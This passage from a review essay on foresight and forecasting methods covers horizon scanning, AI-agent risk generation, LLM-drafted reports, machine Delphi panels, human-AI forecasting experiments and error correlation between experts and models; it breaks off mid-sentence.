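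Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe in detail how issues are ranked in an annual conservation scan. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues, for a starting list of 50 to 125. Everyone scores these anonymously for a combination of novelty, plausibility and possible impact. The organisers keep roughly twice as many as they need and give each participant about five to investigate, usually outside that person's speciality, in the hope of fewer preconceptions. Two or three people therefore examine each shortlisted issue. After a workshop, the group scores the issues again, and the top 15 are published.

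This procedure limits the influence of a confident speaker or a famous name, but the group can't use it to check whether they chose the right 15 issues. An outbreak analyst who rejects a report of pneumonia may learn within weeks that she was wrong, whereas no laboratory can confirm that an issue was novel and important. Retrospective tests help only a little. Bengston and colleagues mention a data-mining system that identified three emerging technologies early when its developers ran it on old data. Those three successes don't show how many other technologies the system missed or how many of its suggestions were wrong.

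### Looking in the rejected pile

The ministry can estimate its misses if someone reads a random sample of what the filter rejects. Suppose an analyst checks 100 of the 900 rejected items each week, and 10 of the 900 matter. On average she will find $100 \times 10/900$, or about 1.1. The probability that she finds none is

$$\frac{\binom{890}{100}}{\binom{900}{100}} \approx 0.31.$$

In about three weeks out of ten, the sample contains no important items, although the filter is missing a fifth of them. Even with 25 important items in the pile, a sample of 100 would contain none of them about one time in 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 missed items, she would have to read about 230.

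Pooling the weekly samples takes less work. After ten weeks the analyst will have read 1,000 rejected items and found about 11 that matter, which is enough for a rough estimate of the miss rate. The ministry has to store rejected items for this to work. It should also mix them into her ordinary queue without their scores, because if she knows she is reading rejects, she will expect them to be worthless.

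The ministry could also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where mistakes are more likely. If the analyst reads 50 of the 100 highest-scoring rejects and 50 of the other 800, each missed item she finds in the first group represents two, and each one in the second represents 16. She should still read some of the lowest-scoring reports, because one that resembles nothing in the classifier's examples may end up there and could be the most valuable in the pile.

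Analysts reject items too, and the ministry should store their reasons with the verdicts. If a second newspaper confirms a story, the ministry will want to reopen an article that an analyst dropped because the source was doubtful, but not one she dropped as a duplicate. Reasons matter even more where the verdicts are fed back into the filter. At GPHIN, analysts' feedback periodically retrains the scoring, according to *Revitalizing the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)* (Carter, Stojanovic and de Bruijn, 2018). The Canadian panel recommended a standard, documented way of labelling articles. A short list of reasons, like the one proposed for demand planners, is probably enough, since Bengston and colleagues warn that complicated forms overburden the people who scan. Horizon scanners can also publish everything they turned down. The organisers of an Antarctic research scan described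 by Wintle and colleagues cut about 1,000 proposed questions to 80 and put all the proposals in a public database.

Two analysts should also judge some of the same items without seeing each other's verdicts. If each analyst keeps 30 items from one batch, and the second analyst's list includes 24 of the first one's, she probably catches about 80% of what matters. If her 30 items are 80% of the total, the total is 37 or 38. Together the two kept 36, so they probably both missed one or two. This calculation assumes that everything they kept matters and that they make their mistakes independently. If the same person trained both, they may miss the same kinds of item, and the true number of misses will be higher.

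In horizon scanning, disagreements between analysts are worth examining. Suppose three analysts score one issue 9, 2 and 2 out of ten, and another 5, 5 and 5. The second issue ranks higher because its average is higher. But the analyst who gave the 9 may know something the others don't, so the group should hear her reason before it drops the first issue.

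## Experts who judge scenarios and risks written by AI agents

Language models can write new scenarios and risks for experts to judge, whereas horizon scanners rank issues that somebody has already found. There is no outcome data, such as sales figures or confirmed outbreaks, to compare these scenarios and risks with, so the experts rate how likely and serious each one seems, reject the weak ones and add any that are missing.

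Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used this approach to look for systemic risks from four AI products. Systemic risks are harms that spread through a whole society or market rather than affecting only a product's users. The products were a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want an assisted death with providers. Chatbot companions are already in wide use, while the assisted-death app is only a concept.

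### A Futures Wheel with simulated participants

The *Futures Wheel* is a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. Participants write a possible event in the middle of a page and ask what would happen if it occurred. They write the answers around the event, then ask the same question about each answer. They usually stop after three rounds.

Fröhling and colleagues replaced the participants with six AI agents, all running GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model from 2025. Each agent's prompt specified a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the third-round consequences were risks. The agents worked separately, and each received only its own earlier answers. One run for the chatbot produced 19 consequences in the first round, 60 in the second and 100 in the third.

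One of the griefbot risks is that lawsuits over AI avatars overload courts around the world, which delays justice and reduces trust in the legal system. The chain behind it could look like this, with the first two steps made up for illustration:

1. Families keep a simulated version of a dead parent.
2. Brothers and sisters sue each other over who controls it.
3. Lawsuits of this kind overload courts worldwide, leading to delays and distrust.

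The prompts required the agents to state every step as a certainty. They also required the third step to have a significant effect on international markets, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, a definition adapted from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A scenario that began with a family quarrel therefore had to become a worldwide problem by the third step, however unlikely that was. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the third would be $0.7^3$, about 34%.

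The researchers ran this process 30 times for each product. The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Each agent then classified its own consequences as risks, benefits or unclear, which left 32 risks for the toy and 58 for the griefbot. Another model compared the agents' lists and removed duplicates, leaving 27 risks for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

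Three of the researchers checked the classification on 75 consequences from one run. The agents had identified all 25 that the researchers considered risks, plus two they had marked as unclear. The removal of duplicates was less thorough, because the prompt covered only items with exactly the same meaning. Three of the 21 risks on the final chatbot list are versions of one prediction, that worsening mental health puts more pressure on health services, so the number of "unique" risks overstates how many different ideas the agents had.

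### How experts rated the risks

The researchers took a representative list of risks for each product and recruited 170 experts through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. The experts were decision-makers, designers, developers, lawyers and healthcare workers who used AI at work and were familiar with risk assessment. Each rated 12 to 16 risks without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them.

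| Product | Technology readiness (1 to 9) | Risks rated | Judged systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot companion | 9 | 25 | 21 (84%) |
| AI toy | 7 | 27 | 27 (100%) |
| Griefbot | 5 | 32 | 31 (97%) |
| Death app | 2 | 26 | 24 (92%) |

The 103 risks in the last column form the study's final list. The paper sometimes gives 103 as the number rated, apparently counting only these. On a five-point scale, average likelihood ranged from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for the toy, and average severity from 3.51 for the chatbot to 3.70 for the toy and the death app. Average novelty was lower, from 2.64 for the chatbot to 2.99 for the griefbot, so the typical rater did not find the risks new.

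The high share of systemic risks mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The third-round prompt asked for systemic consequences, and the raters applied a definition from the same EU source. The researchers also screened raters with a risk that the researchers had already classified as systemic, and kept only those who agreed. This is a sensible way to check that raters have read the definition, but it may have removed people with stricter standards.

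The likelihood ratings are also hard to interpret. Raters saw the product, the final risk and its impact, but not the steps in between. A rater could think that a decline in mental health is likely while doubting that chatbots would cause it. Raters also answered a separate question about whether the risk could plausibly follow from the product, and the average ratings were between 3.73 and 3.81.

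For comparison, 42 professionals and 42 laypeople each completed a Futures Wheel alone on a website. The professionals included teachers for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app. Of the 84 participants, 36 could ask an AI system for suggestions. Without that help, the professionals listed 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. With it, each group listed 13 to 33, about as many as the agents.

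Another 120 experts rated 89 of these human-identified risks. They judged only 24% to 63% of the risks from the AI-assisted groups to be systemic, though elsewhere the paper gives the lower figure as 43%. The share was 12% for psychologists who worked on the griefbot without help. The human risks also scored lower on novelty and originality, mostly between 1 and 2.3, but higher on likelihood and severity.

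Part of this difference comes from the scale at which people described harms. A psychologist noted that a bereaved person might not meet anyone new, which is a believable harm to one person. The agents turned similar concerns into a rise in loneliness across large parts of society, which is a more systemic claim but not a better supported one.

The comparison has other weaknesses. One set of experts rated the machine's risks and another rated the human ones, so differences between the raters could affect the results. Only six people in each group worked on each product. Fröhling and colleagues also report that the human answers contained no political or economic concerns, yet their own lists include corporate monopolies on assisted suicide and higher taxes. They used a model to put each risk into a single category, which may explain the discrepancy.

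### What the leaders rejected and added

Fröhling and colleagues also interviewed seven specialists, whom they call domain leaders, about the toy, the griefbot and the death app. Two or three of them covered each product, and four of the seven were PhD candidates. The specialists reviewed 85 AI-generated risks, set aside those that were unclear or not systemic, and placed the rest on a grid by likelihood and impact.

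Overall, the leaders judged about 75% of the risks written by the AI agents to be systemic, compared with 93% among the online experts. They also disagreed with each other. Of the two who reviewed the death app, one accepted 58% of its risks and the other 92%.

The leaders objected that some of the harms, such as a data breach, could happen with almost any AI product. One leader questioned whether griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion. The leaders found "changes in family values" too vague to assess, and one did not see why an expansion of international health services was a harm. One dismissed a decline in children's social skills because society would adapt. That prediction could be wrong, and the study cannot check it.

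The leaders added 19 risks: six for the toy, six for the griefbot and seven for the death app. Many came from thinking about how someone would use the product. A child might tell the toy about abuse, and no school or police officer would hear of it. Children could grieve when a manufacturer discontinues a toy they love, and millions of discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Griefbots might take over funeral arrangements, or give criminals private material for blackmail. The death app could create a grey market in drugs.

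A few of the additions made an existing risk more precise. The agents had already listed coercion of vulnerable people through the death app, and a leader specified that local governments could use the app to pressure them. This detail is useful because a regulator can do more about a named actor than about "systemic coercion".

The additions also give a rough estimate of what share of the risks the agents found. If the leaders accepted about 64 of the agents' 85 risks and added 19, about 77% of the combined list came from the agents. The true share is probably lower, since two or three people in a short interview won't have thought of everything the agents missed.

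### Testing the division of labour

Fröhling and colleagues recommend using agents to generate a wide range of scenarios and risks, and experts to judge them. The agents produced a lot of material cheaply, and several leaders said that starting from a list was easier than starting from a blank page. One said they had never thought of a few of the risks in that form.

The agents covered a limited range of risks, however. Between 42% and 78% of the risks for each product were social, and none were environmental. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on existing text mostly rearranges risks people have already anticipated. They also didn't compare the agents' output with the output of a single request for a hundred systemic risks, so the study can't show how much the Futures Wheel contributed.

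The division is also less clear than the recommendation suggests, because the leaders broadened the range of risks too. They wrote their additions after reading the agents' list, which may have directed their attention towards some subjects and away from others. An experiment could measure this effect by randomly assigning experts to write their own risks before or after reading the agents', and having the same raters judge all the risks in mixed order.

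No one checked any of the 103 risks against events, so the ratings measure only whether people find a risk plausible, serious and useful. A retrospective test like the one Zhou and colleagues ran on research papers would need a product whose effects appeared after the model's training data ended. Since the product in the chatbot list is already in use, researchers could instead turn "professional expertise drops sharply" into a forecast of the number of practising therapists in a given country and year, and score it later.

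The leaders' corrections changed only the list, because nobody reran the agents with those corrections. Fröhling and colleagues suggest repeated cycles of generation and criticism but did not test any. An engineer could prompt the agents to consider environmental effects and lived experience. Any test of that change should use a new product, because on the old ones the agents could score well just by repeating the leaders' examples.

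### A report drafted by machine

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes a review process with many more cycles. The paper surveys methods of predicting when AI systems will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text between October and December 2025. The team began with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro and later added Claude Opus 4.5.

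The lead researcher wrote structured outlines, and the models drafted sections from what they had learned in training. The team then checked facts and citations, added recent publications and sent problems back to the models. A reviewer might point out an unclear argument, receive a revision, reject part of it and ask again. The team went through dozens of these exchanges. At the end, each co-author independently checked every reference, partly using language models.

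Sarma and colleagues list the faults that kept coming back:

- **Citations.** The models gave wrong years, attributed quotations to the wrong people, and cited the wrong version of a paper or papers that did not exist.
- **Facts.** Drafts contained outdated information, confused separate concepts and made sources sound more certain than they were.
- **Structure.** Drafts repeated points, changed terminology between sections and made claims without enough support.

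Overstated certainty matters most in a report on forecasts. A citation to a non-existent paper is easy to catch once somebody looks it up, but a reviewer will notice that "may" has become "will" only by reading the source closely. Omissions are even harder to catch, because checking every citation can't reveal an important paper that no model mentioned, although the team's own knowledge of the field and its search for recent work would have helped.

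The team saw no sign that the models' errors biased the analysis in one direction. It also says the process produced a more comprehensive and rigorous report more quickly, but it gives no error counts and had no report written without AI for comparison. Because the co-authors checked the references independently, the team could have compared their lists of wrong references, as with the two news analysts' lists, to estimate how many errors nobody had found.

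Most of the corrections changed the conversation and the published text. The models' weights stayed the same, so another team starting from a similar outline should expect similar faults. Newer models may make fewer of them, but the RAND report can't show that.

### The Delphi method

RAND also developed the *Delphi method* in the 1950s. Experts read the same briefing and separately write an estimate with their reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of the estimates and arguments. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons leave a record for others to check.

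A Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. Most of its comparisons used a panel of five copies of one model, each with a different professional role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Using GPT-5.1 to repeat a ransomware study first done with human experts took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

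For a quantity $Q$, panelist $j$'s estimate in round $r$ is

$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = M(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}),$$

where $M$ is the model, $E$ the evidence in the briefing, $\pi_j$ the panelist's role and $F^{(r-1)}$ the summary of the previous round. There is no summary in the first round. Only $F$ changes in later rounds, so the panelists receive each other's opinions but no new evidence. In a human panel, those opinions may include facts that only one expert knows. Five copies of one model have much less to tell each other.

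Many of the quantities that Delphi panels estimate can't be scored, unlike forecasts of events that resolve. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested the panel on known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, hiding one result at a time and asking the panel to estimate it from the others. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for using the average of the remaining agents. The estimates became much worse when the researchers hid the names of the agents and tasks, which suggests that the models were using relevant knowledge. But these tests had only one round, so they don't measure whether Delphi feedback improves accuracy.

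### Machine panels compared with human ones

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies with two rounds of estimates. In the first study, by Murray and colleagues (2025), two expert panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with help from AI models of different ability. The two panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both panels and both models gave higher probabilities for more capable AI.

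The other two studies covered ransomware (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) and how much melting ice sheets contribute to sea-level rise (Bamber and colleagues, 2019). The machine panels' estimates were usually close to the human panels' for probabilities and where a known baseline was available, but they diverged for open-ended counts and over long periods. The table shows median estimates. Those for ransomware are for attackers with the most capable AI in the study.

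| Quantity | Human panel | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, high warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

Agreement with the human figures is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because those figures are not known to be correct. The sea-level study also came out before the models' training data ended, so the models may have learned some of its results. Even so, the first row shows a risk of using a single model. Both models named the same limits on the growth of ransomware, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but one model's number was more than six times the other's. A reviewer who read only the reasons could not have known that the estimates differed so much.

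Feedback brought the panelists' estimates closer together but did not necessarily improve them. In the ransomware study, panelists with different roles but the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after feedback. Panelists with the same role but different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round estimates and the gap between models rather than from the panel's final agreement.

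One question about ransom payments shows how feedback can do harm. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid, and those who did paid an average of $550,000. The question was meant to ask for the average among victims who paid, but it could also mean the average across all successful attacks, which is $0.3 \times 550{,}000$, or $165,000. Four of the five panelists in each machine panel started from the lower figure.

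The fifth Opus panelist estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. After reading that the panel's average was $254,000, it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. If the other four had kept their answers, this change alone would have lowered the average to $194,000, further from the quantity the study was meant to measure. The fifth GPT-5.1 panelist kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed up the two meanings.

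Lorenz and Fritz found the cause by reading the models' reasoning traces, the text a model generates before its answer. They reworded the question, which corrected all eight mistaken starting points, and every panelist in both panels then started within 6% of $550,000. The $165,000 did not appear in the Opus panel's written explanations, so a reviewer without access to the traces would probably have missed the problem.

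A machine panel is easy to rerun, so it can also take account of new evidence. Lorenz and Fritz supplied GPT-5.1 with ice-sheet measurements made after the original sea-level study. The median estimates fell by 11% to 28%, including a drop from 1,178 mm to 941 mm for 2300 under high warming. Yet the new measurements covered only a few years and were within 0.2 mm of the earlier trend, so they provide very little evidence about 2300. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the revision was right. A glaciologist would need to judge that before anyone replaced the old estimates.

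## Forecasters who consult or check a language model

Researchers can score forecasts for the next few weeks or months, but they can't yet check an estimate of the sea level in 2300. Several teams have used short-term forecasts to test whether people and language models forecast better together than separately.

Whether consulting a model improves a forecast depends on the comparison. Suppose a port analyst has a Brier score of 0.15 on her own, and a model would score 0.05 by itself. When she consults the model, her score improves to 0.10. The model has helped her, but using its forecast alone would have been better. An organisation needs to compare the assisted forecast with both the person's unaided forecast and the model's own.

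### A good assistant and a deliberately bad one

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people on Prolific in November 2023 to forecast six numbers for December, including the dollar's value in rubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. After exclusions, 991 people remained.

Every participant had to send at least one message to a chatbot. One group's chatbot was GPT-4 Turbo prompted to act as a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Its instructions were to start from base rates (how often similar things happened in the past) and to give a range. Another group had the same model prompted to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

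The researchers divided each person's error on a question by the spread of the control group's errors on that question, so that all six questions counted equally. The average scaled error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. The assistants therefore reduced error by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

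This is surprising, because the overconfident assistant was a poor forecaster. When the researchers asked both assistants for a direct answer, the overconfident one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the other.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people benefited from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model, which may have made them think harder. A rough figure may also have been enough to help. Most people have little idea, for example, how many commercial flights are in operation. If the true number were 10,000, an assistant that was 46% too high, as this one was, would give 14,600, which is much closer than a guess of 500 or 100,000. On this question, the group with the overconfident assistant had by far the smallest errors.

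The comparison between the assistants also depends heavily on one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, the number of calculations its network performs per second. The answer is enormous, and many people entered figures that were far too low, some possibly the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The median forecast from the group with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times higher, which brought it closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. That ranking is more plausible, but the researchers dropped the question after seeing the results, so the ranking would need to be confirmed on new questions.

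An overconfident assistant may also help individual forecasters while making their group's median forecast worse, though six questions were too few to settle this. Without the hash-rate question, the median's error was 0.28 in the group with the overconfident assistant and 0.15 in the control group. When people guess separately, some guess too high and others too low, so the median may end up near the truth. If everyone consults an assistant that exaggerates, the median shifts too. With all six questions included, however, the overconfident assistant's group had the best median.

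The experiment had no group without a chatbot. Such a group might have done better than all the others, though the researchers think this is unlikely. They also did not test whether people improved on the assistant's own forecasts. That mattered less in 2023, because an earlier test had found that GPT-4's forecasts were no better than random guessing.

### Three ways to use a better forecaster

When the model is the better forecaster, people can make its forecasts worse. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) cites earlier evidence of this from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Ming then ran a pilot study to find out whether the effect depends on how people use the model.

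The 78 participants were students and other adults in Berkeley, California. They worked in teams of three, but each entered their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and the other 14 each had one of four language models. The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Each team answered 10 of the 30 questions, all of which resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

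| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without a model | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Models alone, average of four | | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the models alone. Even those who adopted the model's answer did worse than the weakest model, which scored 7.1. They may have changed its answers or asked it poor questions, but Ming does not explain the gap.

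The people who checked a prior guess would have scored better by answering 50% to every question, so they must often have been confident and wrong. According to Ming's notes, they used the model to support their reasoning rather than challenge it. An analyst who expects a port to close might ask the model why pilots' disputes close ports, receive five good reasons, and raise her forecast from 70% to 95%. If she had asked how such disputes usually end, she might have lowered it.

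The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model divided the work differently, considering for themselves what events could intervene and what the market might be missing, and relying on the model for the parts of the question that data could answer.

These results are a reason to run a larger experiment, but they are weak evidence for any particular way of working. Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, and does not say whether the person sorting them knew their scores. Two of the groups had only nine people each, and each group's members could have come from as few as three teams. The people who reasoned back and forth also scored higher on tests of intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing other people's perspectives. They might have forecast well in any style, so Ming makes no causal claim.

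Ming writes that they "matched or exceeded" the market, but their score of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. Their lead over the four models pooled was only marginally significant ($p = 0.06$). Anyone who copied the market prices would have scored about 3.5. Those prices were public, and Ming does not say whether participants could look them up.

In a separate trial, Ming gave 30 other people a small model that asked questions and withheld answers. Of these, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, and this group scored 4.2. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, about the same as people with no model. Nearly everyone rated their satisfaction with the model at 1 or 2 out of 10. An organisation that removed the answers from its model could therefore lose more accuracy among the copiers than it gained from the extra discussion.

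The score of 31.7 does not measure how well expert reviewers perform. Those nine people started with their own guess and asked the model about it, whereas a reviewer usually starts with the model's forecast. A reviewer could still make the same mistake by deciding on a number first and then looking for support in the model's reasons.

### Averaging a person and a model

People and models can also forecast separately and have their forecasts combined afterward. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tried this with 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. Models and people read the same anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The researchers collected all the predictions by 2 November 2025, before anyone knew the outcomes.

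The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. The researchers split the same comparisons among 346 managers, who judged three pairs each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while on camera and without a search engine. The researchers measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the actual one and about 0 when the predicted order is random.

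The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45, the weakest 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, which was higher than the investor's score but lower than Gemini's. Combining Gemini's ranking with that of another strong model, GPT-5 Mini, gave 0.77, but this gain was not statistically significant.

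Even 0.67 is probably optimistic for a company, because the researchers identified the best investor after the outcomes were known. A company choosing in advance could have picked the one who scored 0.04. But 30 projects is a small sample, and even the gap between Gemini and the best investor could be due to chance ($p = 0.063$).

The tournament tested only averaging. The investors never saw Gemini's analysis, so they couldn't learn from it or point out mistakes. They also had the same information as the model, which removes the usual reason for consulting an expert. Csaszar and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out gains from working together.

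The result might also differ if the objective were to find the few projects that raise a lot of money, which is mainly what an investor wants. The totals ranged from \$10 to nearly \$482,000. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's top five raised only 50% as much, although that investor's full ranking was more accurate than the managers'.

A less accurate forecaster can sometimes improve the forecasts of a more accurate one. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's produced more accurate forecasts than the market alone. Its forecasts evidently contained information that the market price did not yet reflect. A reviewer who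 is less accurate than the model could help in the same way, as long as the two make different mistakes.

### How models compare with the best forecasters

The better the model, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its forecasts, and models have improved quickly. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of questions, which was about as good as crowds of human forecasters in earlier studies but clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

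Lu's questions came from Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their track record, by mid-2027. It then compared ten Pros with the ten best bots on 99 questions from January to April 2026. For a yes-or-no question, the score was

$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}},$$

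where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

Metaculus reports that the bots' average score was −1.25, compared with −20 in the second quarter of 2025. In 2025, when the bots gave the actual outcome 60%, the Pros typically gave it about 73%. By spring 2026, the Pros typically gave it just under 61%. The spring 2026 gap is not statistically significant, and Metaculus would need about 830 questions to confirm it if scores kept varying as much. Teams did matter, however, since nine of the ten Pros, scored individually, beat every individual bot.

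The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar results in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events, so they depend more on judgement than on looking up data.

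This result is open to objection because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. The institute admits that this estimate becomes less reliable over time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* dismisses the comparison for this reason, though the company sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer.

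The other objection concerns questions from prediction platforms, for which forecasters receive the current market price. In a forum post, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions did worse than this price, and that none reliably beat it. A system could rank high just by staying close to the price, but the ministry's questions about ports will rarely have a market price to copy.

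On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of human and AI entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the contest covers only about four months.

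In these results, the best AI systems are roughly as accurate as elite human forecasters on short-term questions. Most expert reviewers are not elite forecasters, and Alur and colleagues note that even specialists often forecast poorly in their own field. A leading system is therefore probably more accurate than a typical port expert on a precise short-term question with plenty of public evidence.

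That may not apply to the system the ministry uses. The strongest systems combine several models with extensive searches. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind those systems. The OECD and World Economic Forum survey found that many foresight practitioners use only off-the-shelf tools.

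### What a reviewer can still add

In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment proposes combining superforecasters with AI. None of the three experiments tested that combination. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, lists several faults that a reviewer can look for. AI systems cannot open some web pages that people can read. They sometimes misapply probability, are too sure of their reasoning, or miss a connection that another forecaster would make.

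The same forecaster estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour, so a reviewer who repeats all of it will add little. She would add more by opening the port authority's page that the system could not load, or by phoning the harbour master. If she finds something new, she can adjust the forecast herself and also give the information to the system and ask it for another forecast. The ministry can then score both. It should also ask her for a forecast before she sees the model's, at least on a sample of questions, so that it has a record of how well she forecasts alone.

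Even people who build forecasting systems struggle to tell which changes help. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. These builders often added complicated features that did not help, and tested changes piecemeal. With its few dozen resolved questions, the ministry could detect a reviewer who makes forecasts much worse, as the nine people in Ming's pilot who checked a prior guess did, but not a difference as small as the one between the Pros and the bots.

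*Conditional forecasts*, such as how likely a port closure is if the government sends a mediator, are among the kinds of question that also remain largely untested. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The minister probably wants to know whether sending a mediator would prevent a closure, which is harder still to answer. Governments tend to send mediators to the worst disputes, so closures could be more common where there is a mediator even if mediation helps. An expert in labour disputes would know this and could check whether the system had allowed for it.

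A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting several years ahead, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

Human review may help least where people and models make the same errors. Astral Codex Ten points out that the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have both underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. If either had checked the other's forecasts on that subject, they would probably have missed the error.

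## When an expert and a model make the same mistakes

Suppose an expert and a model forecast how many ships will dock at a port next month, and 100 do. If the expert forecast 110 and the model 90, their average is exactly right. If both forecast 110, averaging changes nothing, and comparing the forecasts gives no reason to question either. *Error correlation* is the degree to which an expert and a model are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. It ranges from −1, when their errors are perfectly opposed, to 1, when their errors rise and fall together.

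Experts and models can make the same mistakes because they often read the same news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) adds that a model's training data or search results may contain human forecasts, which the model can copy along with their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) notes that most research on AI forecasting has measured accuracy, not whether different models' errors are correlated.

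### An expert who doesn't know how good the model is

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when an expert can be certain to gain from a model whose quality she doesn't know. Their main analysis involves three quantities:

- The *truth*, $\theta$, is what she wants to predict. Here it is next month's container traffic, measured as the difference from an average month in units of 10,000 containers.
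- The *expert's signal*, $\phi_H$, is her own forecast. She has already scaled it so that it is the best forecast she can make alone.
- The *model's signal*, $\phi_{AI}$, is the model's forecast.

The expert's forecasts and the model's both reflect a mix of truth and noise. The expert can find out how closely the model's forecasts follow her own, because she can ask it for as many as she likes. She doesn't know how closely they follow the truth, because outcomes arrive slowly, so she assumes only that they follow it to some minimum degree.

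The measure of closeness is *covariance*, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together. The expert is certain to gain if the error she shares with the model is smaller than the model's minimum covariance with the truth, multiplied by the share of her own signal's variance that is noise. She can therefore tolerate more shared error if the model is better or if she is worse. In symbols, the condition is

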